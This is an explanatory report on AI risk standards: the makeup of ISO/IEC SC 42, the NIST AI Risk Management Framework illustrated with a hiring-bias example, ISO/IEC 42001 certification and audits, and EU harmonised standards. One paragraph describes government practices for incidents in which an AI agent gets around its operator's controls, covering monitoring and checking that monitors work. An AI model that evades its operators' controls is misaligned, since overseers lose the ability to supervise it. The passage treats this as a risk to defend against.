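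An international standard must also be relevant to the regulation, which is harder to show for AI. The agreement covers goods, while companies sell much of their AI as an online service. The technical regulations it covers concern the characteristics of products and how they are made, but ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation runs. The EU could also argue that a standard that lets companies choose their own controls is an ineffective way to protect people's rights.

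Enforcement is uncertain too, because the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since 2019. Trade law gives governments a reason to start from SC 42's work, but it does not force them to copy ISO/IEC 42001.

### Does one country dominate SC 42?

On paper, the United States has a stronger position in SC 42 than China, the country that usually worries people concerned about national control of AI standards. The United States has provided the chair since the committee began, and the current chair's term runs until the end of 2027. ANSI runs the secretariat, as it does for the parent committee, JTC 1. These posts matter because the leadership judges whether the committee has reached consensus.

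The other posts are spread widely. The table combines ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), which lists the officers as of November 2024, with later appointments. It leaves out a newer joint group on financial services.

| Post in SC 42 | Country |
|---|---|
| Chair | United States |
| Secretariat | United States |
| Working group on foundational standards | Ireland |
| Working group on data | China |
| Working group on trustworthiness | Ireland |
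| Working group on uses of AI | Japan |
| Working group on computational methods | China |
| Joint group on testing | United Kingdom |
| Joint group on health | Japan |
| Joint group on functional safety | Italy |
| Joint group on language processing | France |
| Joint group on conformity assessment | Switzerland |

No country has more than two of the twelve posts. The group on foundational standards is especially important for risk management because it wrote ISO/IEC 42001. A Canadian led it from its creation until the end of 2024.

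SC 42 had 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts by September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). SESEC counted over 100 registered Chinese experts that December, which would be roughly one in eight. They had led six of about 40 published standards, mostly on technical subjects such as data quality and computing devices, and were leading five of about 60 active projects. This is a substantial share for one country but far from a controlling one.

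Another useful measure is how many project editors, who manage the drafting of individual standards, come from each country. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 27 reappointments across 12 countries. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, and South Korea had three. China and the United States had only two each, the same as Canada and India.

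The same meeting provides the best evidence against American dominance. The committee agreed to launch ballots on six proposed standards and specifications, and all six went ahead even though the United States objected to four of them. At least two of those four have since become active projects, although the United Kingdom had also objected to both. One is a Chinese-led framework for describing machine learning models, and the other is guidance on the quality of generative AI's output, for which the committee had nominated an Indian editor.

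Counting proposals by official proposer can miss which country's experts lead the work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), on the risks of generative AI, names the committee itself as the proposer, although Chinese experts lead the project. The ballot ran from October 2024 to January 2025.

China's role is growing. The working group on data had an American convenor in November 2024 and a Chinese one by December 2025. China's mirror committee also wants to submit more proposals and lead work on AI governance and trustworthiness, according to SESEC (2025). Success would give China more influence over the subjects that matter most for risk management.

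Across ISO as a whole, the United States Studies Centre found that China's leadership posts rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, giving it the third-largest share. But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of all posts. Countries outside China and the OECD held just 4.5%, so if any countries are being shut out, it is probably these.

The same report cites a study for the US government in which American companies saw little increase in China's effective influence at ISO and IEC. The finding is more convincing because these companies compete with Chinese ones and had reason to complain. In contrast, at the International Telecommunication Union, a separate body with different rules, Chinese companies' share of contributions to standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021.

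None of these figures measures influence directly. Countries' votes are not public, and one good editor can matter more than a dozen experts who rarely speak. Counting by country can also mislead, because a multinational company can have employees in several national delegations.

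## What does the US framework from NIST ask an organisation to do?

NIST asks organisations to decide who is responsible for the risks of their AI systems, work out what harm each system could do, test for that harm and act on the results. It also asks them to keep a record at each step. NIST does not tell them which results are good enough. The AI Risk Management Framework is still in its first version, from January 2023, although the White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise it.

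### Origins and the seven characteristics

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST two years to develop it and required it to be voluntary. NIST released the final version on 26 January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. The framework is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it covers both an employer that uses AI hiring software and the firm that sells it.

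NIST counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as harm to the organisation, so a firm that uses software to rank applicants can't leave the people it rejects out of its risk assessment.

The aim is "trustworthy" AI, which NIST breaks down into seven characteristics. For the ranking software, they would mean roughly this:

- **Valid and reliable:** the software picks out people who can do the job, and keeps doing so over time.
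- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, which is rarely a problem in hiring.
- **Secure and resilient:** outsiders can't tamper with the rankings, and the software recovers if they try.
- **Accountable and transparent:** applicants can find out that software ranked them, and someone answers for the result.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** the firm can describe how the software produces a score and why a particular applicant got a low one.
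- **Privacy-enhanced:** the software does not work out things about applicants that they chose not to disclose.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** it does not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a condition for all the other characteristics, since software that ranks people almost at random is useless even if it is secure. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, when data is scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which in turn affects how fairly it treats people. NIST gives no formula for resolving such conflicts, but it asks the organisation to resolve them openly and be able to justify its choice.

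NIST also warns that a system can be free of harmful bias and still be unfair. The ranking software might shortlist men and women at the same rate while shutting out blind applicants who can't use the online form.

### The four functions

The practical part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, consists of four functions. These divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing something the organisation should have in place or have done. Two from each function give a fair idea of the whole:

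- **Govern** covers how the organisation runs its work on AI risk. Under GOVERN 1.1, it understands, manages and documents its legal obligations. Under GOVERN 2.3, its executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.
- **Map** covers the context of a particular system. Under MAP 1.1, the organisation documents what the system is for, who will use it, where, and whom it might help or harm. Under MAP 1.5, it decides how much risk it will tolerate and writes that down.
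- **Measure** covers testing. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation chooses how to measure the risks it has found, starting with the most significant, and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 2.11, it evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.
- **Manage** covers what the organisation does about the results. Under MANAGE 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the risks that remain for buyers and users.

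The last three functions roughly follow the risk management cycle in ISO 31000. Govern is different because it applies to the whole organisation and supports the rest. NIST expects most users to set up Govern, move on to Map, and then go back and forth between the functions as they learn more.

An organisation can apply all 72 subcategories of the Core or choose among them. The Core is not a checklist, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core*, the web version of this part of the framework. NIST's Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory is also optional.

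### A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70

Suppose the firm tests its ranking software on 2,000 old applications, 1,000 from each of two groups. The software shortlists 300 people from the first group (30%) and 210 from the second (21%). Dividing 21 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.70, so an applicant from the second group is 70% as likely to be shortlisted as one from the first.

The firm should have done much of its work before running this test. Under Govern, it should have recorded that employment discrimination law applies to its customers and possibly to itself, and named the executive who decides on release. Under Map, it should have recorded that employers will use the shortlist to choose whom to interview, and that applicants left off it may never learn why.

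It would also have set a limit for the ratio, which might be 0.80, based on the "four-fifths rule". Under this rule of thumb, adopted by US federal agencies in 1978, a lower ratio is treated as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. NIST tells organisations to follow existing rules and guidelines on acceptable risk, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own where there are none. The NIST AI RMF does not itself include the 0.80 figure.

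Under Measure, the firm should record the two rates, the ratio, a description of the test data and how certain the result is. A gap between shortlisting rates of 30% and 21% could easily be chance if the firm tested only 100 people from each group, but almost certainly isn't if it tested 1,000 from each. If the old applications don't show who has a disability, the firm should write down that it could not test for disability bias.

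The ratio does not show why the results differ, though. Perhaps 400 people in the first group were qualified for the job and only 280 in the second, and the software shortlisted 75% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. The totals would still be 300 and 210, even though qualified applicants from both groups had the same chance. The firm might conclude that the software is fair, or it might suspect its own measure of who is qualified, especially if that measure comes from biased past hiring decisions. The framework does not settle which view is right, but the firm should record the view it took and the evidence for it.

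Under Manage, the firm holds back the release because the ratio of 0.70 is below its limit of 0.80. If the first group's rate stays at 30%, the software would have to shortlist 240 people from the second group to reach the limit, 30 more than it did. The firm could retrain the software or drop the ranking feature. If a retrained version scores 0.82, the firm can release it, tell customers about the remaining gap and keep checking the ratio as real applications come in.

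Suppose a competitor set its limit at 0.65 and gets the same 0.70. It records the limit and the result, and releases its software unchanged. Both firms can truthfully state that they used the NIST AI RMF. Anyone who read the two records would see which firm accepted the larger gap, but NIST does not require either firm to publish anything.

### Why NIST sets no pass mark

NIST deliberately left out a pass mark. It states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and it leaves the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgment. A voluntary product standard can still set a maximum error rate, so the fact that Congress wanted a voluntary framework does not explain the omission.

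NIST doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, partly because that level depends on how a system is used. The framework covers every sector, so a single limit on errors would have to suit hiring software, medical scanners and spam filters. Acceptable risk also changes over time as laws and social norms change.

Another reason is that experts disagree on how to measure many of these risks. NIST warns that metrics can oversimplify, miss differences between groups or be gamed. The firm in the example could reach 0.80 without helping anyone, by adding 30 people from the second group to the bottom of the shortlist, where no employer would call them. NIST adds that laboratory results may differ from results in real use, so even a pass achieved without gaming could mislead.

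One objection is that nobody can fail a framework without thresholds. The competitor with the limit of 0.65 is an example, and a less careful firm could skip the fairness subcategory altogether, since NIST lets users choose which subcategories to use. Even people who want to use the framework may need something more definite. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) sets out to draw "actionable instructions" from the Measure function. It is part of a series for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group.

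The objection is right about public claims. A buyer learns very little from "We follow the NIST AI RMF" unless the company also shows its limits and results. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the records. If the first firm sets a limit of 0.80 in March and releases software that scores 0.70 in June, its own documents prove that it failed its own test. The competitor would have to explain why it considered 0.65 reasonable when a well-known rule of thumb in its field is 0.80. The records therefore constrain both firms, but only if someone outside the company can see them.

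NIST comes close to setting a limit in one place. If a system presents "unacceptable" risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, the organisation should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. But the organisation itself decides whether the risk is unacceptable.

NIST is fairly open about these weaknesses. It concedes that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives, and that a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable" where people can't yet specify how much risk is tolerable. The second limitation could matter a great deal for the most capable models, whose worst possible harms are hard to estimate and have few precedents.

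NIST has kept to the same approach in newer work. Its draft method for evaluating AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), helps organisations build their own tests and does not prescribe standard ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST also grades models itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a service that uses its own data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Buyers can use the grades to compare models, but they still have to decide what grade is good enough for their purpose.

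### Profiles

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. NIST's examples include a profile for hiring, which could pick out the subcategories that matter most to employers and the firms that supply them. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, and compare them to find the gaps.

Profiles are well suited to providing the detail that the main text lacks. A hiring profile could include the four-fifths rule, for example, without applying it to the makers of medical scanners. NIST does not prescribe a template, and other bodies can write profiles too. The US State Department wrote one on AI and human rights, which NIST (2025) described as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society.

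The best-known profile covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST published it in July 2024 in response to an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the profile on its website in June 2026.

The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false statements, leaks of private data, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It suggests actions for each risk and links them to subcategories in the Core. Alation (2026), a company that sells data management software, points out that users still work through the same four functions.

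If the ranking software used a language model to summarise each application, the model might add a degree the applicant doesn't have. The profile would lead the firm to check for such errors before and after release, but it would not set a limit on how many are acceptable.

A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is at a much earlier stage. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note, which describes the planned profile ahead of a full draft. The profile is meant to point operators towards specific practices for using AI in these systems.

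The similarly named *Cyber AI Profile* belongs to a different document, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. NIST published a draft and, after working sessions in April and May 2026, was reviewing the comments on it.

### Has NIST revised the framework?

NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026. The White House ordered the revision in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary*, a web page that reproduces part of the framework, still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress".

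Two later sources also support this. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), which compares the framework with another set of AI controls and was checked on 10 November, still uses the 72 subcategories of the first version.

The title of *NIST AI RMF 1.1 (2026)*, a guide from a website that offers risk management templates, can mislead readers. Under NIST's numbering system, a minor revision would be called 1.1, but no such version exists, and the guide itself advises companies not to wait for the final text.

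The Action Plan's instruction would change some parts of the framework much more than others. It applies most clearly to the third category under Govern, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risk. One of its subcategories calls for a diverse team to inform decisions. The closest the framework comes to mentioning climate change is a subcategory on the environmental impact of training and running models. The generative AI profile covers misinformation more than the framework does, with a section on information integrity.

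The instruction does not mention bias in AI systems, so NIST could read it literally and keep the fairness test in the hiring example. NIST could still weaken MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory that covers this test, since many people associate fairness between groups with DEI. A company that builds its records around MEASURE 2.11 would probably lose little either way, because discrimination law applies to hiring whatever NIST writes.

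Deleting a few references seems unlikely to take 16 months, so NIST may be planning a broader revision or may have had more urgent work. It had already planned a formal review by 2028. For now, a company that wants to use the framework should use version 1.0. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it updates the framework, according to *Measure*, NIST's Playbook page on that function.

### New names at NIST

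The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models and write guidance on their safety. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The renaming did not change the text of the NIST AI RMF, which belongs to another part of the agency, the Information Technology Laboratory.

In February 2026, CAISI launched an initiative to support standards for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. In May, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that contribute to its work. The new name, NIST AI Consortium, also leaves out "safety".

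On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In NIST's recent documents, "SI" therefore usually means ordinary AI, not a machine that surpasses human abilities. Federal agencies were still using both terms in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

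The centre's leadership has also been unsettled. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, the news site The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This could bring the centre's work closer to the president's priorities, but companies may find it harder to treat its guidance as neutral technical advice.

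In October 2026, the centre and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that get around its operator's controls. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, and notifying the government. They are much more specific than the NIST AI RMF, though it is easier to be specific in a document for a handful of companies. They also build explicitly on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

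In November, the centre released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

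## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 covers much of the same ground as the NIST AI RMF, but it consists of requirements that an outside auditor can check. A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing its AI and that an auditor examined a sample of it, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

### The seven clauses

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as in ISO 9001 and other management system standards. A company that already follows one of those standards can add AI to its existing policies, audits and reviews. The table outlines each clause and what the firm with the ranking software might show an auditor.

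| Clause | What the company must do | What the firm might show |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, who has an interest in its AI, and what the system covers | A scope statement that names the ranking software |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the name of the executive who approves releases |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and plan how to assess and treat risks | Its limit of 0.80 for the ratio of shortlisting rates |
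| 7. Support | Provide resources, skilled people and records | Training records for the staff who test for bias |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treat the risks | The test that gave 0.70, and the decision to retrain |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and hold management reviews | An internal audit report and the minutes of a review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | A note on why one release skipped the bias test, and what changed |

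Clause 4 is important because it lets a company set the boundary of its own AI management system. The "organisation" can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. In that case, "top management" means whoever runs the department, so a large company could hold a certificate with little involvement from its chief executive.

The company must also determine its role. A developer, a firm that sells access to someone else's model and a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool can all adopt the standard, but how far its requirements and controls apply depends on the role. A note in the standard refers readers to the NIST AI RMF for a fuller account of the roles. Clause 4 also requires every company to decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI management, a subject that the White House has told NIST to drop.

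### Assessing risks and impacts

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", dropping the words "on objectives" from ISO 31000's definition. A note leaves each company to adopt a view of risk that suits its sector, such as the harm-based one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which product safety standards use.

Clause 6 partly makes up for the loose definition. It requires a company to assess the potential consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, according to the text on iTeh Standards. The ranking firm's assessment must therefore include harm to the applicants it wrongly rejects, as it would under the NIST AI RMF.

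The assessment then follows the usual risk management cycle, but the firm's method must give consistent and comparable results when repeated. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

However, the standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk. The competitor that set its limit at 0.65 could also obtain a certificate if it followed its own process. An auditor could ask how it chose that limit, whereas nobody does so under the NIST AI RMF.

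The AI system impact assessment is separate from the risk assessment. It covers only consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The ranking firm would have to consider employers who reject people automatically on the basis of a score. It would also have to consider the combined effect of many employers using its software. If most large employers in a city bought it, an applicant ranked low because of a career break could be rejected by all of them, and no individual employer would notice. The firm can then use these findings in its risk assessment, where it also considers its own losses.

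ISO/IEC 42001 contains little on how to do either assessment well. It refers companies to ISO/IEC 23894, the AI version of ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments, including when to carry one out and what to record. All three guides are advisory, so a company can't be certified to any of them and can meet ISO/IEC 42001 by some other method.

### Controls and the statement of applicability

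Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, which cover topics such as data, suppliers, the AI life cycle and information for users. The controls are general. The one on verification and validation, for example, requires a company to define and document how it checks its system, but does not specify a test or a passing score. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls.

A company does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It decides which controls it needs based on its own risks, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any. It can also add its own controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, correctly states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

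The company records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each. Part of the ranking firm's statement might look like this:

| Control | Used? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Yes | Tests found a gap in shortlisting rates |
| Event logs | Yes | Employers need to trace how an applicant was ranked |
| Suppliers | No | The firm builds its own model and buys no AI components |
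| Monthly check of the shortlisting ratio | Yes, added by the firm | The mix of applicants may change after release |

An auditor can challenge these reasons. If the firm starts buying a language model to summarise applications, its reason for leaving out the control on suppliers no longer holds.

This statement would be more informative to a buyer than the certificate because it contains the company's actual choices. But the standard only requires a company to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives the company wide discretion to refuse.

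### How an audit works

A first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and looks at records to check whether people do what the documents describe. If the ranking firm's policy requires a bias test before every release, the auditor might pick three releases and ask for the results. The firm would have to correct any serious failure before it could get a certificate.

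The certificate is generally valid for three years. The certification body conducts a surveillance audit every year and a full recertification at the end, according to SQS, a Swiss certification body. Surveillance audits are smaller than the original audit. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

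Auditors look at samples, so they can miss problems. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, two of which it released without the required tests, and the auditor picks eight at random. The chance of missing both is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 64%. A good auditor would concentrate on the riskiest systems, which improves the odds of catching the problem if the untested systems are among them.

Certification bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) covers auditors' competence and the time they should spend, and most of its rules on independence concern consulting:

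- A certification body can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- It can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name.
- It can teach public courses, as long as the content is generic.
- It can point out room for improvement during an audit, but can't recommend a specific solution.

These rules prevent an auditor from auditing its own work. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, which is a more basic conflict of interest.

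### From accreditation body to company

Accreditation is the main check on that conflict, since a certification body that is too lenient risks losing its accreditation. Anthropic (2025) describes a typical chain, in which the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Schellman, an audit firm, and Schellman certified Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. ANAB assessed Schellman's competence but did not audit Anthropic.

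Other companies have used different combinations of accreditor and certifier. The International Accreditation Service accredited Mastermind, the firm that certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat, according to Microsoft (2025).

Buyers need to check that a certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* advertises audits from an ANAB-accredited firm, but states that this accreditation does not yet extend to ISO/IEC 42001 and that the certificates the firm issues for the standard are therefore unaccredited. A buyer who saw only the ANAB name could easily assume they were accredited.

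### What one certificate covers

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is a good example because the full text is public. A-LIGN, an audit firm, issued it to Automation Anywhere, a Californian developer of automation software, on 21 October 2025, and it expires three years later.

The scope is fairly broad, covering the management system behind all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including its AI agents. It includes models the company built itself and its use of other companies' models through services such as Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex. It lists the teams involved, from engineering to legal, and one site, the San Jose headquarters. It also cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025, so a customer knows which document to ask for.

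The products themselves are not certified. The certificate states that it "shall in no way imply" that any product, process or service is certified, including those in scope, and it forbids the company to put the certification mark on its products. The scope mentions only cloud environments that Automation Anywhere manages, so software that a customer runs on its own servers seems to fall outside it. The certificate covers how Automation Anywhere manages a model from Google or OpenAI, but not how those companies built it.

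The certificate lists the company's roles as AI provider and AI user, but its scope includes models that the company developed, and ISO/IEC 42001 puts developers under a separate role, AI producer. The statement of applicability may explain why that role is missing, but the certificate doesn't.

Other scope statements are much less informative. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), from another certification body, advises that the scope should state the organisation's role, its AI activities and their boundaries, and refer to the statement of applicability. A certificate that LGAI Technological Center (2026) issued to the company Qualifyze in August 2026 follows only part of this advice. Its scope is an "Information Security Management System" that supports audit management services, and it does not name a role or an AI system, so a reader can't tell which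 AI the auditor looked at.

A certificate's scope can also be hard to find. AWS's original certificate covered four named services, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a scope that includes its consumer and business products and models. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products fall under which audits, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date but no scope. Anthropic says it makes the certificate available through its website.

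### Overstated claims

Companies often claim more for a certificate than the auditor did. Google (2024) told customers that ISO/IEC 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". An auditor can find that Google has a process for responsible development, but a management system audit does not establish whether a particular version of Gemini was developed responsibly.

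ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, overstates what its certificate shows and corrects this in a footnote on the same page. In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025), the company's general counsel, writes that the certificate validates that its "AI capabilities meet rigorous standards". The footnote accurately limits the scope to the management system that supports those capabilities.

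Auditors tend to claim less for certificates. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2025), issued to Google under a management system standard for business continuity, states that the assessment relied on samples. It offers no assurance about the organisation's performance and no immunity from legal obligations. The same limits apply to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. A certificate also lasts three years, while AI companies release new models every few months, so customers will often be using a model that did not exist when the auditor visited.

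### Is a certificate worth having?

The best argument for certification is that an outside auditor examines the company's records, which the NIST AI RMF does not require. A manager may be less likely to skip a bias test if an auditor could later ask for the results. One audit can also serve many customers, who would otherwise have to rely on the company's word or send their own auditors.

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) makes a similar case, calling ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and arguing that companies want such a mark because governments have been slow to provide clear rules. It concedes that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Claude. An executive at Synthesia, a British AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

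One objection to certification is that the company has too much control over the test. It sets the scope, chooses the risk criteria and selects the controls, and the auditor then checks whether it followed its own decisions. Another objection is the cost, which CEPA expects large companies to absorb, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. Schellman did the audit, as it did for Anthropic. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification* that the process took under three months and found no failures to meet the standard. They credit the maturity of IBM's governance, which is plausible for a company of its size and experience. But an undemanding standard would produce the same result, and the announcement doesn't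 show which explanation is right.

A certificate seems useful for ruling out suppliers that have no management system, but of little help in choosing between two suppliers that both have one. A buyer making that choice should ask for the statement of applicability and for test results on the product itself.

Certificates for AI products may come later. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to draw on an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid checking the same things twice. In July 2026, SC 42 was still writing ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to developing assessment schemes for AI systems, according to Portail Qualité.

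### How many companies have one?

No reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates seems to exist. ISO's annual survey for 2024 covered 16 management system standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The survey counted 1,474,118 certificates to ISO 9001 and 96,709 to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard that is probably the closest comparison.

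Even a figure from ISO would need careful handling. The survey's total for ISO 9001 rose by 76% in a single year, from 837,978 in 2023. This is more likely to reflect a change in which certification bodies sent in data than a real surge in certification. Mesopartner, a consultancy, notes that participation in the survey has varied from year to year, which makes the results hard to compare. Some certification bodies have also confused the number of certificates with the number of sites.

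The accreditation dates suggest that the certification market is young. ANAB accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, Schellman, in September 2024 (Schellman, 2024). UKAS accredited BSI in January 2026, according to CEPA, which also lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. These are some of the most important companies in AI, but they are a poor guide to the thousands of smaller firms that build or use it.

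Demand for certification in Europe may grow now that CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The Irish standards shop dates the European standard to 18 March 2026 and lists British, Dutch, Irish, Spanish and Swedish editions. Certified companies will still need something else to comply with the EU's AI Act, because the Commission has found that ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the Act.

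## How does European Union law give a voluntary standard legal effect?

EU law gives a standard legal effect by changing who has to prove compliance. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the law. The first standard cited under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management, although the Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether the presumption applies to it.

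### Broad laws and detailed standards

The method dates from 1985, when the EU adopted the New Approach. Until then, its product laws tended to spell out technical details, so governments had to agree on each one and amend the law when technology changed. Under the New Approach, the law sets only "essential requirements" and leaves the details to standards. More than 3,600 harmonised standards now support EU laws, according to a Commission proposal (Europaudvalget, 2025).

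An essential requirement defines a result to achieve or a hazard to deal with, but not the technical means of doing so. The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". The firm with the ranking software can't tell from those words which groups of applicants to compare, or how large a gap in the data would be too large, but a standard could provide a method for working this out.

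This division of labour suits AI fairly well, because lawmakers could pass the Act without agreeing on how to measure bias, and a committee can revise a standard without amending the law. But it works badly when the law is ready before the standards. Companies then have only the law's broad wording to follow, which is partly why the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### From request to citation

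A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications. The Commission first requested AI standards from CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and issued an amended request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months.

Their joint committee, JTC 21, then writes the standard. The European Commission has no vote but follows the work closely, according to its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It had registered seven officials as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises how the Act is put into effect. The observers explain the law to the experts and point out problems early. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards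 and how they fitted together.

When CEN and CENELEC deliver a finished standard, the Commission assesses it again, using a checklist it agreed with them. The standard should be consistent with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that last criterion, since the Act requires providers to manage their resources, so the Commission presumably applies the checklist with some flexibility.

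If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal. It can cite a standard with a restriction that excludes part of the text. Before citation, the standard has no special legal effect. If the ranking firm had adopted EN 18286 in August 2026, it would have had good records but could not have relied on a presumption of conformity.

### What the presumption is worth

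The presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission. Suppose a national authority questions how the ranking firm controls changes to its software. If the firm follows a cited standard that covers such changes, it can produce its records and leave the authority to show that something is wrong. The authority could show that the firm does not really follow the standard, or that it breaks the law despite following it.

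The presumption of conformity is useful to providers, but it does not protect them from all enforcement. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can order a provider to address a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when its system complies with the Act. The presumption also does not apply to other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

A provider that prefers another method must show directly that it meets the essential requirements. Its technical documentation must describe its solutions in detail and list any other standards or specifications it used. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which appears in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors, which could use its own technical solution based on an in-depth risk assessment of that particular use.

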